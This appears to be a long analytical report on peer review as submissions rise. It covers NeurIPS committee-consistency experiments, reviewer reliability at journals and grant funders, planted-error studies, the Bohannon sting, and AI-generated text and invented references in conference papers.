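If journals accept 30% of submissions and authors resubmit 80% of rejected papers, each paper is submitted 2.27 times on average. On ScholarOne, acceptances grew by 17% while decisions grew by 43%, so the acceptance rate fell by about a fifth. A fall from 30% to 24.5% would raise that average to 2.53, increasing submissions by 11% even if the number of papers stayed the same. Editors who reject more papers to protect their reviewers therefore add to other editors' submissions.

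Resubmissions between conferences also add to submission counts. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of its submissions. At that rate, it would reject about 23,000 papers in 2026, more than ICLR received in total the previous year. If many of those authors resubmitted to ICLR 2027, a good part of its reported growth came from papers that reviewers had already read.

Most of the other causes have been at work for decades and change slowly, so they explain steady growth of 5% or 10% a year better than a growth rate that doubles within a year or two. AI is therefore probably the largest single reason for the recent acceleration. Its share is unknown, but it is probably larger on arXiv, where submitting takes an author almost no effort, than at journals, where the acceleration is smaller and resubmission accounts for some of it.

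### Why polished writing tells an editor less

An editor who has a few minutes for each new paper relies partly on how it reads. Clear, sophisticated prose used to be a fair sign that the authors had taken care over the rest of the paper. Kusumegi's team tested this by comparing how complex a preprint's writing was with whether a journal or conference later published it. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

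This finding and the one at *Organization Science*, where AI made the writing worse, probably describe the same kind of prose, because long words and complicated sentences score as sophisticated on one scale and as hard to read on the other. Before language models, few people could write such prose without knowing their subject well. Now anyone can, and authors with little to report have the most reason to use it to make their work look impressive.

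A made-up example shows what this does to screening. Suppose an editor receives 100 submissions, 30 strong and 70 weak, and sends the well-written ones to reviewers. At first, 80% of the strong papers and 20% of the weak ones are well written, so the editor sends out 24 strong papers and 14 weak ones, and 63% of the papers under review are strong. If AI raises those shares to 90% and 80%, the editor sends out 27 strong papers and 56 weak ones. Reviewers then read 83 papers instead of 38, and only about 33% are strong, compared with 30% if the editor had picked at random.

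Editors cannot fix this by preferring plainly written papers, because good writing still indicates a better paper when a person wrote it, and editors usually don't know how much of a manuscript is AI text. Someone has to read the argument to sort the papers, which takes longer. Achim cites evidence that AI-generated papers can look plausible even when the reasoning connecting their claims to the evidence breaks down. His own model, one of several theories of what happens when papers become easy to produce, starts from this loss of information about a paper's quality.

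There are two reasons to be careful with the reversal. Quality is measured by publication, which depends on editors and reviewers, and some of them may mark down a paper because it sounds like a chatbot. The old signal was also unfair to researchers with good results and weak English, and AI now lets them compete on their results.

Poor presentation can also hide good work. Mathematicians quoted in *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a report on arXiv by the Polish radio station RMF24, say that some AI-generated papers correctly solve known problems but are hard for people to follow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that he now needs AI tools to pick out the valuable papers from each day's new ones.

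## How often reviewers agree

Once polished writing no longer separates strong papers from weak ones, editors depend more on reviewers' judgment of the argument. That judgment helps only if other reviewers would have reached much the same verdict. Reliability is the extent to which independent reviewers or committees agree about the same paper, and researchers measure it by having two groups judge the same papers separately.

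### Measuring agreement

Suppose two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers. They both accept 13, each accepts 12 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 63.

The disagreement rate, the share of papers that get different verdicts, is 24% here. Accept precision, the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepts, is 52% (13 of 25). The disagreement rate is useful to an author who wonders whether a second committee would have decided differently. Accept precision is more useful to someone reading the accepted papers, because it leaves out the many papers that both committees reject.

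Both measures depend on how selective the committees are. If each committee accepted 25 of 100 papers at random, the chance that the first would accept a given paper and the second reject it would be 0.25 × 0.75. The reverse is equally likely, so they would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of papers. Chance-corrected agreement, usually reported as Cohen's kappa, is the share of this chance disagreement that the committees avoid. With 24% disagreement, kappa is 1 − 24 ÷ 37.5 = 0.36. Kappa is 0 when committees agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

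Two committees' scores can correlate even when the committees would accept different papers. If one committee gives four papers 4, 5, 6 and 7 points and the other gives them 5, 4, 7 and 6, the scores correlate at 0.6, because both committees rate the last two papers above the first two. But if each committee accepted only its highest-scoring paper, they would choose different papers.

Most studies of journal and grant review report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in individual scores that comes from differences between the papers. If differences in the papers' quality produce a variance of 1 and disagreement between reviewers adds a variance of 2, the ICC is 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.33.

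### Two committees at NeurIPS

The best evidence on decisions comes from NeurIPS, where the programme chairs have twice sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran in 2014. They sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the field. Submitting authors answered each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted to accept it. Area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but reviewers did not.

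Four papers dropped out. Of the other 166, both committees accepted 22, the first alone accepted 21, the second alone accepted 22, and both rejected 101. They disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. The main text of the 2021 paper gives 25.0%, but its appendix gives the correct proportion. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55.

Before the results came out, Cortes forecast 25% disagreement, Lawrence forecast 20%, and the median answer to a public forecasting question was about 30%. The result was close to these forecasts. Researchers were still startled to learn that each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, although that follows from the same counts.

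Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment as programme chairs in 2021 and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). This time neither reviewers nor area chairs knew about the experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
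| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at their average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351). Their actual disagreement rate was 35% below chance, compared with 31% below chance in 2014, so in both years it was closer to chance than to zero.

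The apparent improvement since 2014 probably isn't real. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their first reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreement because authors tend to withdraw papers with poor reviews. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers (26.6%), which is 31% less than expected by chance, the same reduction as in 2014. About half of the accepted papers would change whether or not the withdrawn papers are counted. The 2014 estimate of that share is much less certain because each committee accepted only about 43 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38% to 64%.

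In 2021, some authors put more effort into defending the copy of their paper with the better scores, and in 50 cases they replied only to that copy's reviewers. This could have made the two committees disagree more, but the conference accepted only two of those 50 papers, so the effect was probably small.

Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but review decisions did not become measurably more arbitrary. This is evidence against the idea that volume alone ruins reviewing. However, submissions have more than tripled since 2021, and neither experiment covers that growth.

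After the 2021 decisions, the chairs let area chairs and senior area chairs see the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The chairs received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. If borderline verdicts on either side of the acceptance line count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

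Other disagreements were more serious. In 24 cases the reviewers on each committee were unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite verdicts. Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The programme chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, judging that each had a fatal flaw.

### Stricter selection, more luck

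The 2021 data suggest that conferences would make less dependable choices if they accepted fewer papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' notes on which papers could move up or down to estimate what would have happened at other acceptance cut-offs.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee rejects | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
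| Only talks and "spotlight" papers | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All accepted papers except borderline ones | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and spotlights, and only three papers were on both lists. This is partly because area chairs also considered how many people a talk would interest, which depends more on taste than judging a paper's soundness does. Noise also affects selection more at the top of the ranking, because few papers are far better than the rest and small differences in scores decide which of many similar papers a committee picks.

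François (2015), in *Arbitrariness of peer review*, offered a simple explanation of the 2014 result. In this model, committees always reject papers that fail basic standards and in effect accept each of the others at random with probability y. If a share x of papers meets the standards, the acceptance rate is x × y and accept precision is y. Using an early estimate of 40% for accept precision, François calculated that 56% of submissions met the standards. If the model is right, a conference could make its decisions almost perfectly consistent by accepting every paper that meets the standards.

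The coin-toss model is too simple to fit the 2021 figures. Under the model, an acceptance rate of 22.7% and an accept precision of 49.4% imply that 46% of submissions met the standards. If the conference had accepted 34.4% of papers, the model predicts that the second committee would have accepted 34.4 ÷ 46 = 75% of the first committee's choices, but the estimate from the area chairs' notes is only 57%. Committees make errors at every level of quality, and a conference that accepted more papers would still make many inconsistent decisions near its new cut-off.

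### What more reviews buy

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal. They treated each of about 6,000 scores from 2014 as a sum:

score = quality of the paper + harshness or generosity of the reviewer + reviewer's own view of this paper

The model attributes a variance of 1.28 in review scores to the paper's quality, 0.24 to the reviewer's harshness and 1.27 to the reviewer's own view of the paper. Here "quality" means whatever the reviewers' scores for a paper have in common, whether or not the reviewers are right. Chairs can correct for harshness by comparing a reviewer's scores across papers. About half of the remaining variance is quality and half is the reviewer's own view, since 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. That view could be expert insight, taste or a misreading, and the model doesn't distinguish between them.

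Averaging several reviews cancels out part of these personal views. If quality has a variance of 1 and each review adds noise with variance v, the average of k reviews has noise of only v ÷ k. Two independent averages of k reviews then correlate at

correlation = 1 ÷ (1 + v ÷ k)

Arbuzov and colleagues chose v = 2.45, because three reviews per paper then give the correlation of 0.55 that the 2014 committees produced. At their figure of two hours a review, the cost rises like this:

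| Reviews per paper | Hours per paper | Correlation between two independent averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.87 |

Each extra review adds less than the one before. Moving from three reviews to eight would have raised total reviewing time for NeurIPS 2026 from about 184,000 hours to about 491,000. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the same change would raise the chance of acceptance from 74% to 90% for a paper whose true rank is between the top 3% and the top 10%. According to the same table, dropping from three reviews to two would lower the correlation from 0.55 to 0.45.

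The two estimates of noise do not match. The half-and-half split implies v = 1.27 ÷ 1.28, or about 1, and three reviews per paper should then give a correlation of 0.75, well above the 0.55 the committees reached. The most likely reason is that reviewers of the same paper discuss it and adjust their scores, so they share opinions that a separate committee would not. With v = 2.45, which matches the committees' correlation, the reviewer's own view accounts for about 71% of the variation in a single score, so "half" is better read as a minimum.

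The overlap between accepted lists also fits the higher noise figure better. Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with the half-and-half split and found that two committees should share just over 60% of their accepted papers. They attributed the lower observed figure of 50% to the small sample, but the 2021 experiment had five times as many papers and the overlap was again about half. The model by Arbuzov and colleagues, which they did not fit to the accepted lists, predicts 50.5%.

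### Journals and grant panels

Agreement between reviewers is about as low outside machine learning. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34. The average fell to 0.23 under a model that gives large studies more weight and assumes every study has the same true reliability. The NeurIPS figure of 0.29 for a single review lies between these two averages.

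Small studies tended to report higher agreement. According to Bornmann and colleagues, a study of 100 manuscripts would typically find a reliability of 0.40, and one of 500 manuscripts would find 0.34. They suspect that journals publish small studies mainly when the result is high, so the true average may be nearer the lower estimate. They found no clear difference in agreement between the natural, medical and social sciences, or between journals that hide authors' names from reviewers and those that don't.

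The average kappa was 0.17, about half the NeurIPS figure, but the two measure different kinds of agreement. NeurIPS compared whole committees, each of which had pooled and discussed at least three reviews, while journal studies usually compare single reviewers.

Researchers have studied grant applications even more closely, because funders keep records of every score. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, list single-reviewer intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. The figure was only 0.29 at a Norwegian funder after an intervention meant to raise agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

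Their calculation is another form of the averaging formula above. If one review has an ICC of r, then v = (1 − r) ÷ r, and a correlation of 0.75 requires k = 3 × v reviews. A journal with an ICC of 0.34 would need six reviews and NeurIPS would need eight, but most journals collect two or three.

The Austrian records can be used to check the formula. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals, about 2.8 ratings each. With an ICC of 0.26 for one rating, the formula predicts an ICC of 0.50 for the average of 2.8 ratings. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports that the ICCs for averaged ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.55 across the fund's six research areas.

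Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to find out why reviewers disagreed. Reviewers' stable habits explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, differences between applications explained 24.1%, and 55.2% remained unexplained. A funder would therefore gain very little by replacing its most eccentric reviewers. Similarly, in the NeurIPS model, reviewers' general harshness accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores. The Norwegian funders' ICCs averaged 0.50 to 0.65, higher than in the earlier studies. Their applications had nearly five reviews each, which may explain part of the difference if these figures describe averaged scores.

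Reported agreement is much higher for some grant schemes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found generally very high agreement among reviewers of European Union research fellowships and networks, even before they met to settle on a common score. This may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. If nearly all proposals are good, reviewers will give similar high scores whether or not they agree on which are best. A funder that has to choose between good proposals needs reviewers to agree on the ranking.

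### What reviewers comment on

Scores and decisions leave out most of what reviewers write. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study in which scientists rated human and AI reviews, also compares the criticisms human reviewers make of the same paper. The researchers split the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms, about nine per review. Another reviewer of the same paper made the same criticism in only 25.8% of cases. In 43.8% of cases, another reviewer commented on the same part of the paper, such as a particular figure or claim, though often to say something different.

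The researchers used a language model to match the criticisms because there were more than 65,000 pairs to compare. The model agreed with human judgments on 92.7% of a test set, and they corrected the percentages for its errors. The sample was narrow because journals had accepted all 82 papers, and 73 of them appeared in *Nature Communications*. Reviewers of a badly flawed paper might make more of the same criticisms, since several would probably notice the main flaw.

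The low overlap shows how much one reviewer leaves out. If all criticisms were equally easy to think of, a reviewer who makes a quarter of another's points would make about a quarter of all the points worth making, and three reviewers together would make about 59%. In practice most reviewers make the same obvious points, so the true coverage is probably lower.

The scientists who rated these criticisms did not always agree either. Two experts rated the same 908 criticisms and agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But they considered most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed on about 80% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. They agreed only 60% of the time on how much a criticism mattered.

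Reviewers can be more useful to an editor when they make different criticisms. An editor who sends a paper to a statistician and a cell biologist wants them to notice different things, which may lead them to different recommendations. Bornmann and colleagues cite one researcher who sees too much agreement as a sign that the reviewers are redundant, and another who argues that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents many views of good research.

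This argument is weaker when a conference mostly ranks papers by average score. An editor who reads two different but sound reports can use both, and the authors can fix both sets of problems, but averaging the scores loses much of that benefit. Even if every disagreement were reasonable, a paper's acceptance would still depend on which reviewers it happened to get.

### Agreement and being right

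Committees can agree with each other and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept the papers with the most references, which would agree perfectly. Mistakes may even do less harm when committees are inconsistent, because a good paper that one committee rejects can be accepted by another. If all reviewers shared a bias against the paper, it would be rejected everywhere.

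Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later to test whether reviewers had picked the right papers. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few very famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, out of 1,264. Of those 680, 427 had appeared in other journals or conferences. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

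The evidence for this conclusion is moderate. Chance would not easily produce the gap between the two correlations. But accepted papers had all scored well, and a correlation shrinks when the scores cover only a narrow range. This probably explains part of why the correlation among accepted papers was only 0.05, and the same reviewers' scores might have predicted citations better if the conference had accepted papers at random. The correlation among rejected papers may be stronger than 0.22, because many of the 584 papers that Cortes and Lawrence could not trace were probably poor and rarely cited. Even so, a correlation of 0.22 means that scores explain only about 5% of the variation in citations. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

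In 2014, one NeurIPS committee confirmed about 83% of the other's rejections but only half of its acceptances. This gap doesn't show that reviewers agree better on rejections, because rejections are more common and so match more often by chance. Committees that accepted a quarter of papers at random would confirm 75% of rejections and 25% of acceptances. For both rejections and acceptances, the real committees got about a third of the way from chance to full agreement.

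The same caution applies to a similar pattern in grant reviewing. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the fundability of 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. Yet their scores for the poorer applications were further apart, so they agreed that these applications fell below the funding line but not on how far below.

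Reviewers predicted citations slightly better when asked directly about influence. In 2014 they also marked whether a paper might have a major impact, and those marks correlated with the citations of accepted papers at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to cite. If so, reviewers' confidence may predict citations less well now that authors can use AI to make any paper read clearly.

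Good papers may also have no single order of merit for reviewers to find. In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs asked authors to rank their own submissions. Co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better around a third of the time, even though they knew the work far better than any reviewer.

Citations measure influence, and an influential paper can still be wrong. To find out how many mistakes reviewers catch, researchers have to give them papers whose errors are already known.

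## How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers who agree on a verdict may all have missed the same mistake, so researchers at medical journals have measured error detection separately from agreement. They inserted mistakes into manuscripts, sent the manuscripts to the journals' own reviewers, and counted how many of the mistakes each reviewer reported. The share of a paper's errors that a reviewer reports is called the error detection rate.

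### Planted errors

In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues reported sending reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented report of a migraine drug trial that contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied found, on average, about a third of the major errors and a little under a quarter of the minor ones. Two-thirds missed that the results did not support the paper's conclusions.

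Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn published a similar experiment from the *BMJ* the same year. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight. A few found four or five, and quite a lot found none. They also hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither change affected how many weaknesses reviewers found.

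The *BMJ* then tested whether training would help its reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) invited 1,256 of them, and 609 agreed to take part. The team disguised the origin of three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Every reviewer received the first paper. One group then attended a one-day workshop, another worked through a training package at home, and a control group had no training. All three groups received the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

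| Test paper | Errors counted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

On the second paper, reviewers who had used the package found 3.14 major errors on average and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Training therefore helped reviewers find about one more of the nine errors. On the third paper the difference was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each reviewer's performance on the first.

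*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, combined the *BMJ* trial with three at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where reviewers received training, feedback from editors or advice from a senior colleague. Across 616 reviewers, these measures had no detectable effect on the quality of reports. Results differed between the trials and the margin of error was wide, so a modest benefit is still possible.

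According to the same meta-analysis, the *BMJ* reviewers spent 117 minutes on a paper if they had been trained and 109 if they had not. That is close to the two hours that Arbuzov and colleagues allow for a proper conference review. At that pace, experienced reviewers who had volunteered for the trial found about three in ten of the major errors.

### What the low counts mean

Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they wrote down. Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* at the time, later used the eight-error test to argue that peer review doesn't work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who had been one of the reviewers, disputed his argument in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller list, which they never requested. In her view many reviewers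 would have done the same, so a count of errors listed understates the number they could see.

Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers probably stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. But early stopping cannot explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported the fewest errors. In Baxt's test, reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance reported 17%. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the same pattern among *BMJ* reviewers. The error they found most often was biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. On each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. The counts are therefore best read as a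 minimum for what rejecting reviewers noticed, though they are probably close to the actual number for the rest.

Reviewers also differed from one another more than chance would produce. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each of the nine errors in the first paper, the standard deviation (a measure of how far counts typically lie from the average) would be at most about 1.4 errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers, reports that it was 1.9. Some reviewers were evidently more thorough than others, or more willing to write a long report. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, while those who went on to review more papers had found 2.67, so the later averages come from a slightly better group.

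The experiments had other artificial features. The reviewers in the training trial knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them more careful or less so. Some found through a literature search that a test paper came from a published article, and either assumed it was sound or suspected sabotage and looked harder. The papers were also far worse than those the *BMJ* normally sends to reviewers, and nobody knows whether a reviewer is more or less likely to spot one serious error in an otherwise good paper.

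All the test papers were medical, so these experiments do not show whether a reviewer's chance of catching a false step in a proof or a flawed machine learning benchmark is higher or lower than 30%.

Readers do even worse when they have to compare numbers within a paper. An NHS summary of research on peer review describes a test in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, finding about two each on average. A discrepancy is a set of statements that cannot all be true, such as two different totals for the same group of patients. Finding one requires the patience to compare every table with the text, but no medical expertise.

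### What three reviewers catch together

Journals use several reviewers partly so that one will notice what another misses. If each reviewer catches a given error with probability 0.3, and their chances are independent, the probability that all three miss it is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

The three reviewers together would miss about a third of the errors. They would report about six of nine major errors, although each alone would report fewer than three.

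In practice reviewers are likely to miss the same errors. Roughly half of the *BMJ* reviewers found the biased randomisation, so they must have found the other eight major errors only about a quarter of the time on average. They often missed errors about the context of the study. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and any one reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each easy error and a 10% chance of catching each hard one. The average is still 30%, but extra reviewers help much less than if every error had a 30% chance of being caught.

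| Reviewers | Errors all of them miss, if every error is equally hard | Errors all of them miss, if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 53% |
| 3 | 34% | 43% |
| 4 | 24% | 36% |
| 8 | 6% | 22% |

An editor would need nine reviewers to catch 95% of errors if all errors were equally hard to find, and 22 if half were hard. In the extreme case, every reviewer would find the same 30% of errors and miss the other 70%, so adding reviewers would not help. An editor can avoid some of this overlap by choosing reviewers with different expertise.

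A fourth reviewer also helps only if the other three work as hard as before. Suppose a conference divides the same total reviewing time among four people instead of three. If the chance of catching an error is proportional to the time spent, each reviewer's chance falls from 30% to 22.5%, and the four together miss 0.775⁴ = 36% of errors, slightly more than the 34% that three reviewers would miss at 30% each. If each reviewer also relaxes because three others are reading the paper, and the chance falls to 20%, they miss 41%. An editor who sees four reports might still think the paper was checked more thoroughly.

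### A flawed paper sent to 304 journals

The calculation assumes that editors act on the errors reviewers report. John Bohannon, a journalist writing for *Science*, tested the whole process in 2013. He wrote a fake study with obvious scientific flaws, claiming that a chemical from a lichen stopped cancer cells from growing, and submitted versions of it to 304 open-access journals under made-up names.

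The *BMJ* (2013) reported that 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it by the time *Science* went to press. Of the others, 29 seemed to be defunct and 20 had not decided. Most of the decisions came without any peer review. Only 36 journals pointed out the flaws in their comments, and 16 of those accepted the paper anyway.

Fewer than half of the 255 decisions involved review, so at most 127 journals reviewed the paper. The 36 that noticed the flaws were therefore at least 28% of those that reviewed it. That is near the rate for a single reviewer in the planted-error experiments, though the comparison is loose because a journal may have used several reviewers. More worrying, nearly half of the journals whose reviewers caught the flaws accepted the paper anyway.

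Bohannon's choice of journals limits what his test can show. He drew 167 from the Directory of Open Access Journals and 121 from the librarian Jeffrey Beall's list of possible predatory publishers, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). Another 16 appeared on both, so 45% of the sample was on Beall's list. Bohannon did not send the paper to any subscription journals, as the neurobiologist Björn Brembs pointed out the day after publication, so the test cannot show whether open-access journals were worse than subscription journals. Some established open-access journals, including *PLOS ONE*, rejected the paper. The 62% acceptance rate describes a mixture of ordinary and dubious journals in 2013, and it could have been higher or lower with a different mixture.

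### Invented references

Language models have since added a kind of error that is much easier to confirm than a flaw in a trial's design. A model asked to find sources or format a bibliography sometimes cites a paper that doesn't exist. Anyone can check such a reference by searching for it.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, searched for invented references in 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that they confirmed at least 100. These appeared in 51 papers, each sent to at least three reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. The month before, the company had found 50 in papers under review for ICLR 2026.

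GPTZero has a commercial interest in these results. It raised $10 million from investors in 2024, and its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired it to check future submissions for fabricated citations. But an independent analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer science conferences, described in a *Nature* feature (2026), found at least one potentially invented reference in 2.6% of the 2025 papers, up from about 0.3% in 2024. GPTZero's 51 papers are 1.1% of those it searched, so the company does not seem to have exaggerated, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because GPTZero counted only confirmed cases.

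The rise between 2024 and 2025 is probably real, though the checking method could account for some of it. Databases take time to index new work, so a search may miss a genuine recent paper.

These counts don't provide an error detection rate, because nobody recorded how many invented references reviewers caught. Reviewers may not even have seen all the invented references at NeurIPS, since authors can add references to the final version after acceptance. The ICLR cases are better evidence because the references were already in the submissions reviewers received, but most reviewers probably never looked for them. Checking 40 references at one minute each would take 40 minutes, a third of a two-hour review, and a program can do most of that work.

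An invented reference is also weak evidence about whether the paper's results are right. NeurIPS told Fortune that an author might have given a model a partial description of a source and asked it for a formatted reference, in which case the source could be real and the entry wrong. The author still submitted a bibliography without checking it, which gives an editor some reason to question the rest of the paper.

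### What review improves

The *BMJ* reviewers were better at recommending rejection than at finding errors. All three test papers should have been rejected, and about three-quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second and third. If each of three reviewers independently recommends rejection with probability 0.75, at least two of them will do so 84% of the time. An editor can therefore reject most papers this bad even when each reviewer finds under a third of the errors. But the authors learn about only some of the errors, and they may correct those and submit the paper elsewhere with the rest intact.

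Review also improves the papers that journals accept. In 1994, Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 manuscripts at *Annals of Internal Medicine* before review with the versions that were ready for publication. Assessors scored each version on 34 aspects of its reporting, and the average score rose on 33 of them. The share of aspects with an adequate score rose from about 75% to 82%. The largest gains were in how authors discussed their study's limitations, how far they generalised from it, and whether they gave confidence intervals.

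Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues found a similar gain in 2020 when they compared biology preprints with their published versions. The published versions reported about 5 percentage points more of the information the team looked for. The gap was also about 5 points when the team compared unrelated samples of preprints and published papers.

Neither comparison isolates the reviewers' contribution. Editors and copy-editors also asked for changes, and the authors had months to notice problems themselves. The gains could also understate the value of review, because the authors knew reviewers would read their first versions and may have written them more carefully. A comparison of two versions of the same paper cannot measure that effect.

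Both teams scored how well the papers reported the research. A paper that describes its methods fully and states its limitations scores well even if the central calculation is wrong. The assessors, like most reviewers, read the text but did not repeat the analysis.

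## What reviewers do not check: code, data, computations and proofs

Reviewers usually receive a manuscript and perhaps some supplementary files, but they often have no access to the data or code. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*, a guide by statisticians, notes that journals rarely require authors to submit either. Without them, a statistical reviewer can judge whether a method suits the question but cannot confirm that the authors programmed it correctly. The planted-error experiments measured how many mistakes reviewers find in a text, so they do not show how often reviewers miss programming errors.

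### What reviewers open

*Use and mis-use of supplementary material in science publications* argues that reviewers rarely check the supplementary files they have, especially when these are far longer than the article. One paper in *Science*, for example, had 25 supplementary figures and 58 supplementary tables. Its main text mentioned 9 of the figures and 17 of the tables, so a reviewer who followed those references would have missed the other 57 items.

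At NeurIPS 2019, a machine learning conference, about 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their submission, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. For the rest, either the authors had answered wrongly or none of the reviewers had noticed the code.

At two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, roughly one reviewer in six seems to have found submitted code useful. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) reports that 18.3% of the reviewers surveyed at ICML had looked at code and found it useful, and that code was useful in 1,315 reviews at NeurIPS 2019. NeurIPS had about 6,700 submissions that year. If each received three reviews, about 8,000 reviews dealt with papers that came with code, and the code was useful in 16% of those. Other reviewers may have opened the code without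 finding it useful, and those who looked at it did not necessarily run it.

Papers with code received higher scores at NeurIPS, but this doesn't show that reviewers relied on the code, because careful authors may be more willing to share it. *Reproducibility in NLP* found that acceptance rates at the language-processing conferences it covers were nearly the same for papers with and without a link to code.

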